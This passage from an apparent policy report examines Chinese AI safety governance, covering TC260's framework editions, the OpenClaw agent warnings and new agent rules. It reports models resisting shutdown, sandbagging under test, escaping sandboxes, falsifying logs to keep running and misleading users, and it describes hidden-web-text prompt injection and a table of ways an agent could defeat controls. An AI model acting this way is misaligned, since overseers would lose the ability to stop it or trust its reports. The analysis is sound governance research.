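The most common explanation for the delay is that the leadership puts development first, and there is plenty of evidence that it does. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) calls for expanding the programme. In February 2026 Premier Li Qiang asked for a "comprehensive push" in AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

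Slow growth makes this more urgent. China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year in the 2000s and now grows by around 5 percent, while its working-age population is shrinking. Officials hope that AI will let fewer workers produce more. When Wang promised a law at the press conference, he also said that China had more than 56,000 smart factories. The technology site IT Home (2026) reports that he wanted to use AI first for dangerous and exhausting work, such as mining and disaster relief. Delaying such tools could lead to deaths as well as financial losses, so an official who worries about delay may also be worried about safety.

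American limits on chip exports add to the fear of falling behind. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard that people working with Huawei's AI chips considered them about two generations behind the leading foreign ones (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). They also heard that Chinese developers still trained most of their frontier models on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad, and spent engineers' time adapting models to domestic hardware. In 2024, Sheehan judged that Chinese leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety.

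Several people told Graylin that the chip limits also harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Graylin also found that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a government requirement and mostly don't prioritize loss of control. If he is right, the chip shortage explains only part of the missing testing, and laboratories with more chips might still skip it unless the state required it.

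#### Rejecting the danger or accepting it

A government that puts development first may doubt the scientists, or it may believe them but fear delay more than the danger. Better evidence of danger would do little to persuade officials who already believe the warnings. They would need to hear that a safety measure would cause little delay or that competitors will accept it too.

Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, comes close to rejecting the danger. In a Party theory magazine, Yang (2026) called panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. He described AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. This does not answer the scientists' main worry, and neither does CAICT's focus on self-awareness. Yang also recommended risk warnings and emergency response, so he evidently thought AI could go badly wrong. He is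 a professor, and his essay is not a statement of policy.

Li and Wang seem closer to accepting the danger but fearing delay more. Li called in February for the push to spread AI and warned in June about losing control of it. Wang described safety as a global challenge at a press conference on new sources of growth. Neither said openly that delay would do more harm than a catastrophe, or estimated the harm from either. The view that they fear delay more is an inference from what the government promotes and what it leaves optional. In Hong Kong, Gao Wen argued for development more directly, but as an adviser.

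The strength of the argument also depends on the safety measure. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American ones, and the government makes them spend two months testing each frontier model before release. Their releases would then be at most eight months behind, and the gap wouldn't grow with each model as long as they could train the next one during the tests. A year's pause in training would put them a year and a half behind. Fear of falling behind is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose a pause, especially one that rivals might not observe, than to oppose testing. It is hardly a reason to oppose requiring companies to report dangerous incidents.

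### How much of this is peculiar to China

The US government also wants to win the AI race, and American politicians often cite China as the reason not to regulate. Because both governments want to win, that desire cannot explain a difference between them. The table compares China's existing rules with laws elsewhere and with the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police".

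| | Which developers | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the models | Binding; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly those with models above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report critical incidents, tell the state about risks from internal use | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
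| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| US federal accord | The six signatories | Internal controls, a board committee, an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| China | Mainly providers of public AI services | Test content and file the service; ethics review for some highly autonomous AI | Binding, but with no duty to test for loss of control |

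Neither China nor the United States has a national law requiring developers to test frontier models for loss of control, though China is stricter about ordinary chatbots. The development-first explanation may be true of both governments, but it can't show why China in particular discounts the warnings.

The contrast with Europe is clearer, but it doesn't prove that Europeans are more worried. The EU regulated AI even though it is further behind at the frontier than China is. But few of the leading developers are European, so most of the cost of the EU's rules falls on foreign companies. A Chinese law would mainly affect companies that the government wants to succeed. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. Zhou's proposal is broader, since it would let the State Council halt development too.

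The development-first explanation fits California less well. The state is home to several leading developers and would lose jobs and tax revenue if they left, yet it passed a law that covers models evading their developers' control. It could do so partly because the law mostly requires disclosure, which costs a large company little. A government can therefore want its AI industry to win and still require companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks.

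American states can act on AI even when the national government prefers voluntary promises, as California did. Chinese cities and provinces also write AI rules, but they have less reason to follow California's example. Graylin reports that China assesses regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor who made a local laboratory delay a model would risk poor marks on most of these and get little credit for any disaster the delay prevented. Local experiments are therefore more likely to teach Beijing about robots and self-driving cars than about loss of control.

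China's filing system for chatbots already provides much of what a frontier law would need. A national law could add a duty to report dangerous test results and incidents, including those from models the public never sees. Wang's promise of disclosure suggests that at least one powerful agency considers such a duty compatible with growth. If the final law includes this duty, China would move closer to California's position without having to accept a pause.

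## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 to 2026

While the national AI law remained pending, TC260 described catastrophic risks in increasing detail. The committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. The framework is a long, nonbinding list of AI risks with technical and administrative remedies. By the third edition, TC260 was describing models that refuse to shut down and asking whether people can keep up with AI that improves itself. Chinese regulators have clearly heard the scientists' warnings, but they have turned few of these passages into binding requirements.

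### What changed between the editions

TC260 released the first edition of the framework on 9 September 2024. It aimed to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The second edition followed on 15 September 2025. The third came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

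In the table below, the description of the third edition comes mainly from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The descriptions of the first two editions come from Sheehan and Singer and from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | TC260 | TC260 and CNCERT | TC260, with CAC-linked bodies, institutes and companies helping to draft |
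| Loss of control | Future AI might seek power and compete with humans for control | New principle: "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Some models have reportedly refused to shut down or hidden their abilities |
| AI that speeds up its own development | Future AI might copy itself and become self-aware | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" |
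| Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse | Less detailed than in 2.0 | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons | The Foreign Ministry cited this edition when a reporter asked about biological weapons |
| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Defects spread downstream; criminals can train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
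| Countermeasures | International cooperation and shared good practice, among others | "Circuit breakers", "one-click control", no weapons data in training | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a risk framework for agents |

In 2024 TC260 wrote only that nobody could rule out a future AI escaping control. Two years later it treated some uncontrolled behaviour as a present weakness of AI models, writing that a model trying to finish a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. It cited industry reports of models altering or disabling the script meant to shut them down. Other models had noticed they were being tested and performed badly on purpose or concealed what they had done. Models had also broken out of isolation to raise their test scores and entered real systems outside. TC260 named no companies,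 but the examples resemble the o3 shutdown experiment that CAICT had described and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

None of these examples required AGI or self-awareness, unlike the loss-of-control scenario that CAICT had rated medium-low. TC260's text therefore weakens the argument that the whole danger is remote. It better supports the view of officials who think the danger can't yet be governed, because TC260 also wrote that such behaviour makes safety evaluations harder to trust. If a model can tell when it is being watched, a good result may show only that it behaved well during the test.

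In the preface, TC260 went further, writing that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It called for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. This is close to the scientists' concern about an intelligence explosion, although the preface contains no estimate of how fast the acceleration is or how far it might go.

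In its guiding principles, TC260 weighs these dangers against innovation and development. It calls for development and *anquan* to have equal weight, but in the same sentence makes innovation and development the "first priority". It also asks for active research into commonly agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks, so officials are to promote innovation now while they study what the guidelines should be. TC260 does call for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development", which it lists after the public's rights, the public interest and national security.

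#### Open models and weapons

According to Sheehan and Singer, the second edition contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 worried that defects in a popular model would spread to every product built on it. It proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. By 2026 TC260 had identified the harder problem, that users can strip out a model's safeguards and its developer can't then update every copy.

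It criticised closed models in the same paragraph, saying that their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Both criticisms are fair. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, whereas a company can correct a closed one on its own servers. Most leading Chinese developers release open models, so treating the two problems as equal also suits the industry.

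Sheehan and Singer judge that the 2025 edition contained perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 feared that extremists could acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. It proposed leaving sensitive weapons data out of training. That would help, but it wouldn't prevent retrieval, because a model can look up documents that weren't in its training data. Someone with an open-weight model could also train it further on the missing material.

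The day after the third edition came out, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. In the answer reported by the business outlet Yicai, the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, cited China's general commitment to prevent misuse and pointed to the new framework, but didn't mention biology.

### How a recommendation becomes a duty

TC260 called the first edition "essential technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024). Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary.

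TC260 also drafts national standards, so it can start turning the measures it recommends into technical requirements, which ministries can then adapt for their own industries.

Risk grading shows how quickly this process can begin. In the second edition, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely they are used. Ten days later, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the 2026 edition has an appendix of grading principles with five levels of risk. These principles are still guidance, but ministries can copy them.

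The choice of factors matters for frontier AI. A developer's most capable new model, used only by 50 researchers to write code, would score high on intelligence but low on scale, and internal research might not count as a sensitive use. A much weaker chatbot that advises millions of hospital patients would score high on both scale and sensitivity of use. If an official averaged the scores, the chatbot would get more attention. That makes sense for the risk of bad medical advice, but less sense for loss of control, because a single copy of a model could cause it. A standard could avoid this by putting any model above a certain level of ability in the highest grade, however few people use it.

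Some of the standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force about a year after the first framework appeared. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media already required labels on misleading content, so this is weak evidence that TC260 can turn an entirely new concern into law as quickly.

### What followed the warnings about frontier risks

#### Stopping a system

Human control is the recommendation about frontier risks that has come closest to becoming a legal duty. In 2025 TC260 wrote that people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of an AI system. For "extreme situations", it also suggested circuit breakers, which stop a system when something goes wrong, and one-click controls that let an operator stop it.

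In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents with a similar principle. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. It also lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. By September officials had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first such standard.

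The events happened in the order one would expect if officials were developing the recommendation into a rule. But the similar wording doesn't prove that the framework caused the policy, since the science ministry's expert committee had already written about human control in 2021.

A requirement for an off switch would also need a test. TC260's own examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts, so a company could install a switch and still fail to stop its model. A useful standard would require companies to put the controls where the model can't alter them. It would also require a test that gives the model a task it can finish only by avoiding shutdown and counts how often it tries. An inspector could run this test without deciding whether AGI is near.

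#### Keeping weapons knowledge out of models

The proposal to leave weapons data out of training has had less visible effect. China's main standard for public chatbots makes companies check their training data for "illegal and unhealthy" content, but the government issued it in April 2025, five months before TC260 made the proposal. None of the standard's 31 risks is specifically about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some members of CnAISDA test whether models would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but China has no known requirement written specifically for this risk.

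Deciding what data to remove is difficult because a chemistry student and a terrorist may need some of the same facts. A filter broad enough to stop the terrorist could make a model useless for research on medicines or pesticides, which is a good reason to define the forbidden data narrowly. A regulator could still require tests of whether a finished model gives a beginner substantial help with a weapon.

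#### AI that improves itself

TC260 asked for "vigilance" about recursive self-improvement on 14 September 2026. Three days later, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published a plan for achieving it. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI would first carry out improvements designed by engineers, then begin to choose its own upgrades, and later decide what new information or experience it needed. In the last stage, it would keep improving the methods by which it improves AI.

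The researchers gave no timetable. They wanted strict safeguards, including verified test environments where developers could check that an update was safe before using it. They also argued that automating AI research could give developers a competitive advantage. The day before TC260 released its framework, Z.ai had said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

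The researchers must have done most of their work before they could read TC260's warning, so it would be unfair to say they ignored it. But the Shanghai laboratory is state-backed, so their plan shows what the state already permits and partly pays for. The state seems to have decided to pursue self-improving AI while watching it. It would have little reason to warn about self-improvement if it thought it was impossible, and it would not let a state-backed laboratory plan for it if it were determined to prevent it. The warning is not known to come with any specific duty, such as telling an authority when AI systems begin to do a large share of a company's research.

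### The emergency plan, the white paper and the companies' promises

Other official texts also mention severe AI risks but require even less of companies. The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 lists AI *anquan* alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, which makes AI one of the hazards officials have to prepare for and may help them decide who should respond to an accident. But *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so it could cover a sabotaged power grid as easily as a model that resists shutdown. The plan also directs officials to prepare for emergencies rather than requiring developers to prevent them.

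The November 2025 arms control white paper is more specific, but it warns only about AI combined with dual-use chemicals, so it is not evidence of official concern about AI-designed viruses or loss of control. It explains government policy on a subject of international negotiation and creates no duty for Chinese AI companies.

The companies' promises look more practical. In December 2024, 17 companies signed domestic safety commitments, promising to test their models, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. CnAISDA's expanded version, from July 2025, also covers frontier risks and international cooperation. According to IT Home, CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to carry out the commitments.

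Outsiders have little evidence of whether the companies have complied, but CAICT's tests of coding models provide some. All 15 models came from three of the original signatories, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Seven months after the companies signed, CAICT rated only four of the models low risk or better.

These results don't prove that any company broke its promise. Some of the models may have been older than the pledge, and a company can test a model thoroughly and still release it with poor safeguards. If the pledge sets no test result at which a company must withhold a model, that is a weakness of the pledge. CAICT also anonymised most of its findings, so the public can't easily compare a company's promise with its performance. Publishing each signatory's results would take little effort and would make the promised disclosure much more useful.

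### Whether Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging

Sheehan and Singer see the framework as a sign of real concern and a guide to later standards, and they concluded that its main audience was domestic. The first edition had led to work on Chinese standards, and TC260 released the second at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before world leaders met at the UN. Sheehan and Singer had considered whether China wrote the framework mainly to impress foreigners, since TC260 publishes an official English translation and the second edition calls for international cooperation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that TC260 wanted to advance global rules through the UN, the G20 and other bodies.

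Chinese experts have read the framework similarly. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft AI standards, told Chinese readers that the 2025 edition had brought existential risks into policy. A researcher quoted in China Daily said that one of its new sections went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". Their comments are some evidence against the view that TC260 added catastrophic risks only for a foreign audience, though both experts had reason to praise an official text.

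China Media Project was much more sceptical in 2025, before the second edition appeared. It objected to a claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". It also questioned Singer's view that the companies' pledge showed a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers. It argued that the Party uses the vocabulary of AI safety but puts its own political security first.

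Its best evidence comes from the signatories. Ten of the 17 companies in the pledge had also contributed to the chatbot standard, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan had also contributed to the standard. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, but when China Media Project asked its model about Taiwan's democratisation, the model answered that no such process had taken place.

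This shows that the same companies work on political control and on safety in the Western sense, but not that they or their regulators are insincere in their concern about catastrophe. A company can train its chatbot to give the Party's answer on Taiwan and also to refuse to explain how to produce nerve gas. Clark would recognise only the second aim. China Media Project makes the stronger argument that AI which helps an authoritarian government control public opinion may itself be a catastrophic risk. On that view, a Chinese standard could prevent one catastrophe while contributing to another.

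The third framework has passages that support both interpretations. It describes shutdown resistance and deception in terms that a Western safety researcher would accept. It also lists supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls among AI's inherent *anquan* risks, which the English contents page calls "inherent safety risks", although English readers would not usually expect "safety" to cover trade disputes. OhmyNews adds that the framework covers threats to national ideology and that its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. The commentary argues that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of the state and society.

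Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A Party that puts its own power first therefore has a reason to prevent the catastrophe that Yao and Zeng fear. The Party's priorities differ from theirs on a model that obeys people perfectly but discusses human rights more freely than the Party wants, or one that helps the police watch dissidents.

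If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework's passages on catastrophic risk should gradually turn into standards, tests and legal duties. China Media Project's account suggests that requirements for political control will keep getting priority, while the promises about catastrophe stay vague. Events in 2026 partly support both views. The agent policy and the planned mandatory standard support Sheehan and Singer. So does a warning on 1 September from Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, who according to Outlook India called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

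The chatbot standard, which sets pass marks for forbidden content, supports China Media Project's view. Two years after TC260 first described a future AI competing with people for control, no known Chinese rule requires developers to measure whether a model would attempt this. These facts best fit Tse's view that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

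The mandatory agent standard could make it clearer which account is right. If it focuses on restricting what agents may say and registering who runs them, it will extend China's existing controls. A requirement to show that people can stop an agent that is trying to avoid shutdown would be new. The Party would have its own reasons for wanting such a test, but it would be just as useful to people who don't share those reasons.

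## The OpenClaw warnings and the rules for AI agents

Many ordinary people in China began installing the AI agent OpenClaw while officials were still drafting standards for such agents. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a large language model operate a computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it, and it came out in November 2025 as ClawdBot, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026). It can carry out tasks that a chatbot would only explain, such as tidying an inbox, so the user has to give it access to files and accounts and let it run commands.

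### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, and people in China called setting it up "raising a lobster", a phrase that went viral in February 2026. By early March about a thousand people had queued outside Tencent's offices in Shenzhen to "adopt" one, and installers were charging 500 yuan (about $75) for a home visit. Some customers had already paid another 199 yuan to have it removed, according to the Chinese news report *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026). These figures don't measure how many people in China used OpenClaw. A university security notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, put the number of copies exposed on the open internet worldwide at more than 340,000.

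Local governments encouraged the craze. *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026) mentions supportive policies in Hefei and Shenzhen. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Shenzhen's Longgang district offered companies up to 2 million yuan for developing new agent "skills", as well as vouchers for 40 percent of the cost of a "digital employee". ForkLog, citing Bloomberg, also reported that related Chinese companies had gained more than $100 billion in market value since the start of March.

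### What the agencies warned of

Central agencies issued a series of warnings over about six weeks:

- On 5 February the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database reported "relatively high security risks" in certain versions, according to AI Safety in China.
- On 10 March CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, reported. It warned of hidden instructions in web pages, misread commands, malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities. Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) lists its advice, which was to tighten network controls, protect passwords and keys, check where plugins come from and install security updates.
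- On 11 March the vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that it told users to install official updates, limit the program's exposure to the internet and give it as few permissions as possible.
- On 17 March the Ministry of State Security warned that attackers could take over devices and steal data, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). It advised users to limit permissions, verify add-ons and run OpenClaw in an isolated environment.
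- On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association issued separate guidance for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. They told ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer walled off from the real one, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*.

The hidden instructions show why an agent is riskier than a chatbot. An attacker can add text to a web page, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI agent that reads it to send its stored keys to a certain address. If a user then asks OpenClaw to summarise the page, the model may treat the hidden text as an order. A chatbot without tools would have no keys to send, but OpenClaw has both keys and an internet connection.

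The state security ministry called its guidance a "safe lobster farming manual" (安全养殖手册), and the topic got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. *Anquan*, the word translated here as "safe", mostly meant protection from attackers. The manual taught people how to keep using their OpenClaw "lobsters" rather than telling them to stop. The state was stricter with its own staff and restricted OpenClaw on government devices, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

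One incident came closer to what the scientists fear. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that a user found OpenClaw deleting emails in bulk and couldn't stop it. This was loss of control on a very small scale, although the user could presumably have unplugged the computer. CNCERT classed such events as "misoperation" and listed them between hidden instructions and malicious plugins. Most of its advice suited the other dangers on its list, which involve an attacker or a software bug. Updates and plugin checks do little to prevent errors in how a model interprets its owner's instructions.

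### TC260's work on agents

TC260 wrote a draft practice guide for OpenClaw that covers everything from installing the program to removing it. On 20 March, three days after the farming manual, it announced its new AI safety working group, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Three of his four deputies come from cybersecurity or police bodies, including CNCERT. Concordia AI later joined the group.

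On 4 April, TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which include agent safety, along with risk grading, data protection, human-like services, safety guardrails and a way to assess how mature an organisation's AI security is. Loss of control is not a separate item, though work on agents or guardrails could include it.

TC260 then published a 90-page report on how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. It identified 11 threats, most of them operational. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they include data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others. A law firm's guide on Mondaq gives a medical example in which someone contaminates a hospital's knowledge base, a treatment agent changes the medication, and a second agent passes the wrong plan on to many patients. This could kill people even if humans were still able to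 switch the agents off.

Two of the countermeasures, "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", bear more directly on loss of control. The first limits what an agent may do by itself, and the second lets people step in. TC260 also proposed eight new standards and gave six of them priority for the next year or two. The first is a general security framework, and others cover testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents and the grading of applications. The framework and the testing standard could include ways to stop an agent, but none of the six is known to be specifically about that.

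The same measure can be effective against an ordinary fault and much weaker against an agent that resists control.

| Measure | Ordinary use | How an uncooperative agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | A hijacked agent can leak less | Obtain permissions that nobody gave it |
| Plugin checks | Keep out add-ons that steal passwords | Nothing to defeat if the fault is in the model |
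| User approval | Stop a mistaken payment | Mislead the user about what it is doing |
| Activity logs | Trace the cause of a leak | Falsify the logs |
| Stop controls | Halt a task that has gone wrong | Disable the controls |

Chinese researchers have already seen agents falsify logs. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Agents facing a possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed these situations to elicit misbehavior, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in an office. But the results do show that a regulator can't rely on records the agent can edit.

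### What has become binding

The May 2026 agent policy described in the previous section goes further than the warnings in dividing decisions between the user and the agent. It asks for a clear distinction between decisions only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the policy, points out that this could turn ordinary product features into regulatory questions, such as whether an agent may make payments or delete files. The three agencies that issued the policy left those questions for later.

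They proposed stricter treatment for sensitive sectors, where regulators would decide what agents may be used for and could require filing, testing and recalls. They would rely more on companies' own assessments for office work and entertainment. The law firm's guide calls the text a policy document. A company can't be fined for breaking a principle that no regulator has yet put into a rule.

On 4 November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a convention on agents. Caijing describes it as a way of carrying out the May policy's call for self-regulation. According to Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, the signatories promised to monitor agents, build in circuit breakers for abnormal behaviour and leave users in final control of important matters. The promise on circuit breakers took up a suggestion in TC260's framework from a year earlier, but the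 convention is still voluntary.

The industry ministry issued something firmer two days later, in a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. The technology site IT Home lists the main requirements:

- Developers must check that an agent works properly with each device, including how it uses permissions and carries out tasks.
- The device must pass a check of its agent during the tests for connecting to the telecom network.
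- A manufacturer that upgrades an agent over the internet must submit a plan beforehand and a report afterwards. It may offer the upgrade formally only after the ministry has organised an expert assessment.
- An agent may not force its way into an app whose developer has not agreed to it.

A manufacturer has a strong reason to comply because the checks are part of getting a network licence. The rule on upgrades also deals with a weakness of one-off testing, since an agent can change after it passes. However, the last rule requires the consent of the app's developer, and the user's right to the final decision remains in the May policy. A copy of OpenClaw installed on a laptop also appears to fall outside the device checks, so the firmest rule on agents so far may not cover the program that caused the alarm.

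Chinese companies use the same word, 智能体, for AI agents and customised chatbot characters, so enforcement figures need careful reading. *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that Shanghai's internet regulator removed more than 14,000 "agents" in a campaign against misuse of AI. The figure appeared alongside news of the companion-app rules, and many of those agents were probably chatbot characters that couldn't operate anyone's computer.

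### Whether cybersecurity brings distant risks into policy

The OpenClaw case seems to support the idea that officials notice a distant risk once it appears as a security fault in a popular product. Agencies could respond quickly because they already had a vulnerability database, an emergency team and ways to reach the public. People forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, cited OpenClaw in arguing that a good agent should honestly tell its user about risks. The May policy came out less than two months after CNCERT's alert.

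The official explanation of that policy also gives some direct evidence of motive. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and high permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". But the official did not mention OpenClaw when explaining the background, and described the policy as a way of carrying out AI Plus, which already had adoption targets for agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the policy includes 19 typical uses, from scientific research to social governance. The government would probably have issued a policy on agents even without the surge of interest in OpenClaw.

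Some of the safety work also began before CNCERT's alert about OpenClaw. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February, and officials were already drafting agent security standards. On 10 February, a month before the alert, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception and loss of control. AI Safety in China expected OpenClaw to speed up the work on standards that was already under way.

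The security measures also suit a government that wants people to use agents, because safer default settings or plugin checks make cautious companies more willing to use OpenClaw. The quick response to OpenClaw is therefore weak evidence that officials would agree to hold back a more capable agent.

The danger being addressed also changed as the warnings became policy. The companies that launched the November convention blamed possible loss of control on technical defects or outside attacks. Yao and Zeng worry about a system that works as built and is not under attack, but still acts against people's wishes. Checking only for defects and attacks could miss that danger.

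Many Chinese experts doubt that such a system would get far. According to Geopolitechs, they think the American scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit its computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. This is a serious argument, and it explains why the Chinese measures emphasize permissions. But it depends on people setting those limits, and in March the authorities warned the public that OpenClaw's default settings were fragile and its permissions often excessive. The argument is more convincing for a bank with a good security team than for someone who paid a stranger 500 yuan to install an agent.

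### What this approach would miss

Like the chatbot filing rules, these checks would mostly miss a model that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an unreleased model to write its code. It sells no device that needs a network licence and puts nothing in an app store. No customer will complain about missing emails, and the company may not want to publish a fault in the model. Yet the copies could be the company's most capable agents, with access to the code used to train their successors.

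Security agencies are also used to learning from faults that somebody notices, which may work less well as agents improve. Researchers at Fudan University built an automated system for testing agents and found that weaker ones caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. When a clumsy agent deletes an inbox, users report it within minutes, but a change that an agent hides in a company's software may never reach a vulnerability database. Officials who wait for a fault in a popular product may therefore see the less dangerous failures first.

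Testing before release could find some of this behaviour, and CAICT's new benchmark has categories for it. Its first published results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results.

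## Beijing's response to American incidents and calls to slow down

The AI failures that drew the most attention in 2026 happened in the United States, so Chinese officials could study them as outsiders. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

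In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic researchers said that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and one researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it.

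Officials in Beijing could see all this as support for Zeng and Yao. They could also see it as a rival's excuse for holding China back, because in the same essay Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China.

### A commentary that blamed American laxity

On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in under the byline Zhong Yan. In the title, Zhong asks who should take the blame if AI escapes control. Zhong explains that OpenAI lowered its models' safeguards to test how complex a cyberattack they could carry out, but gave them no direct internet access. The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and searched its servers. Zhong compares them to a student who leaves an exam to look for the answers in the teacher's office.

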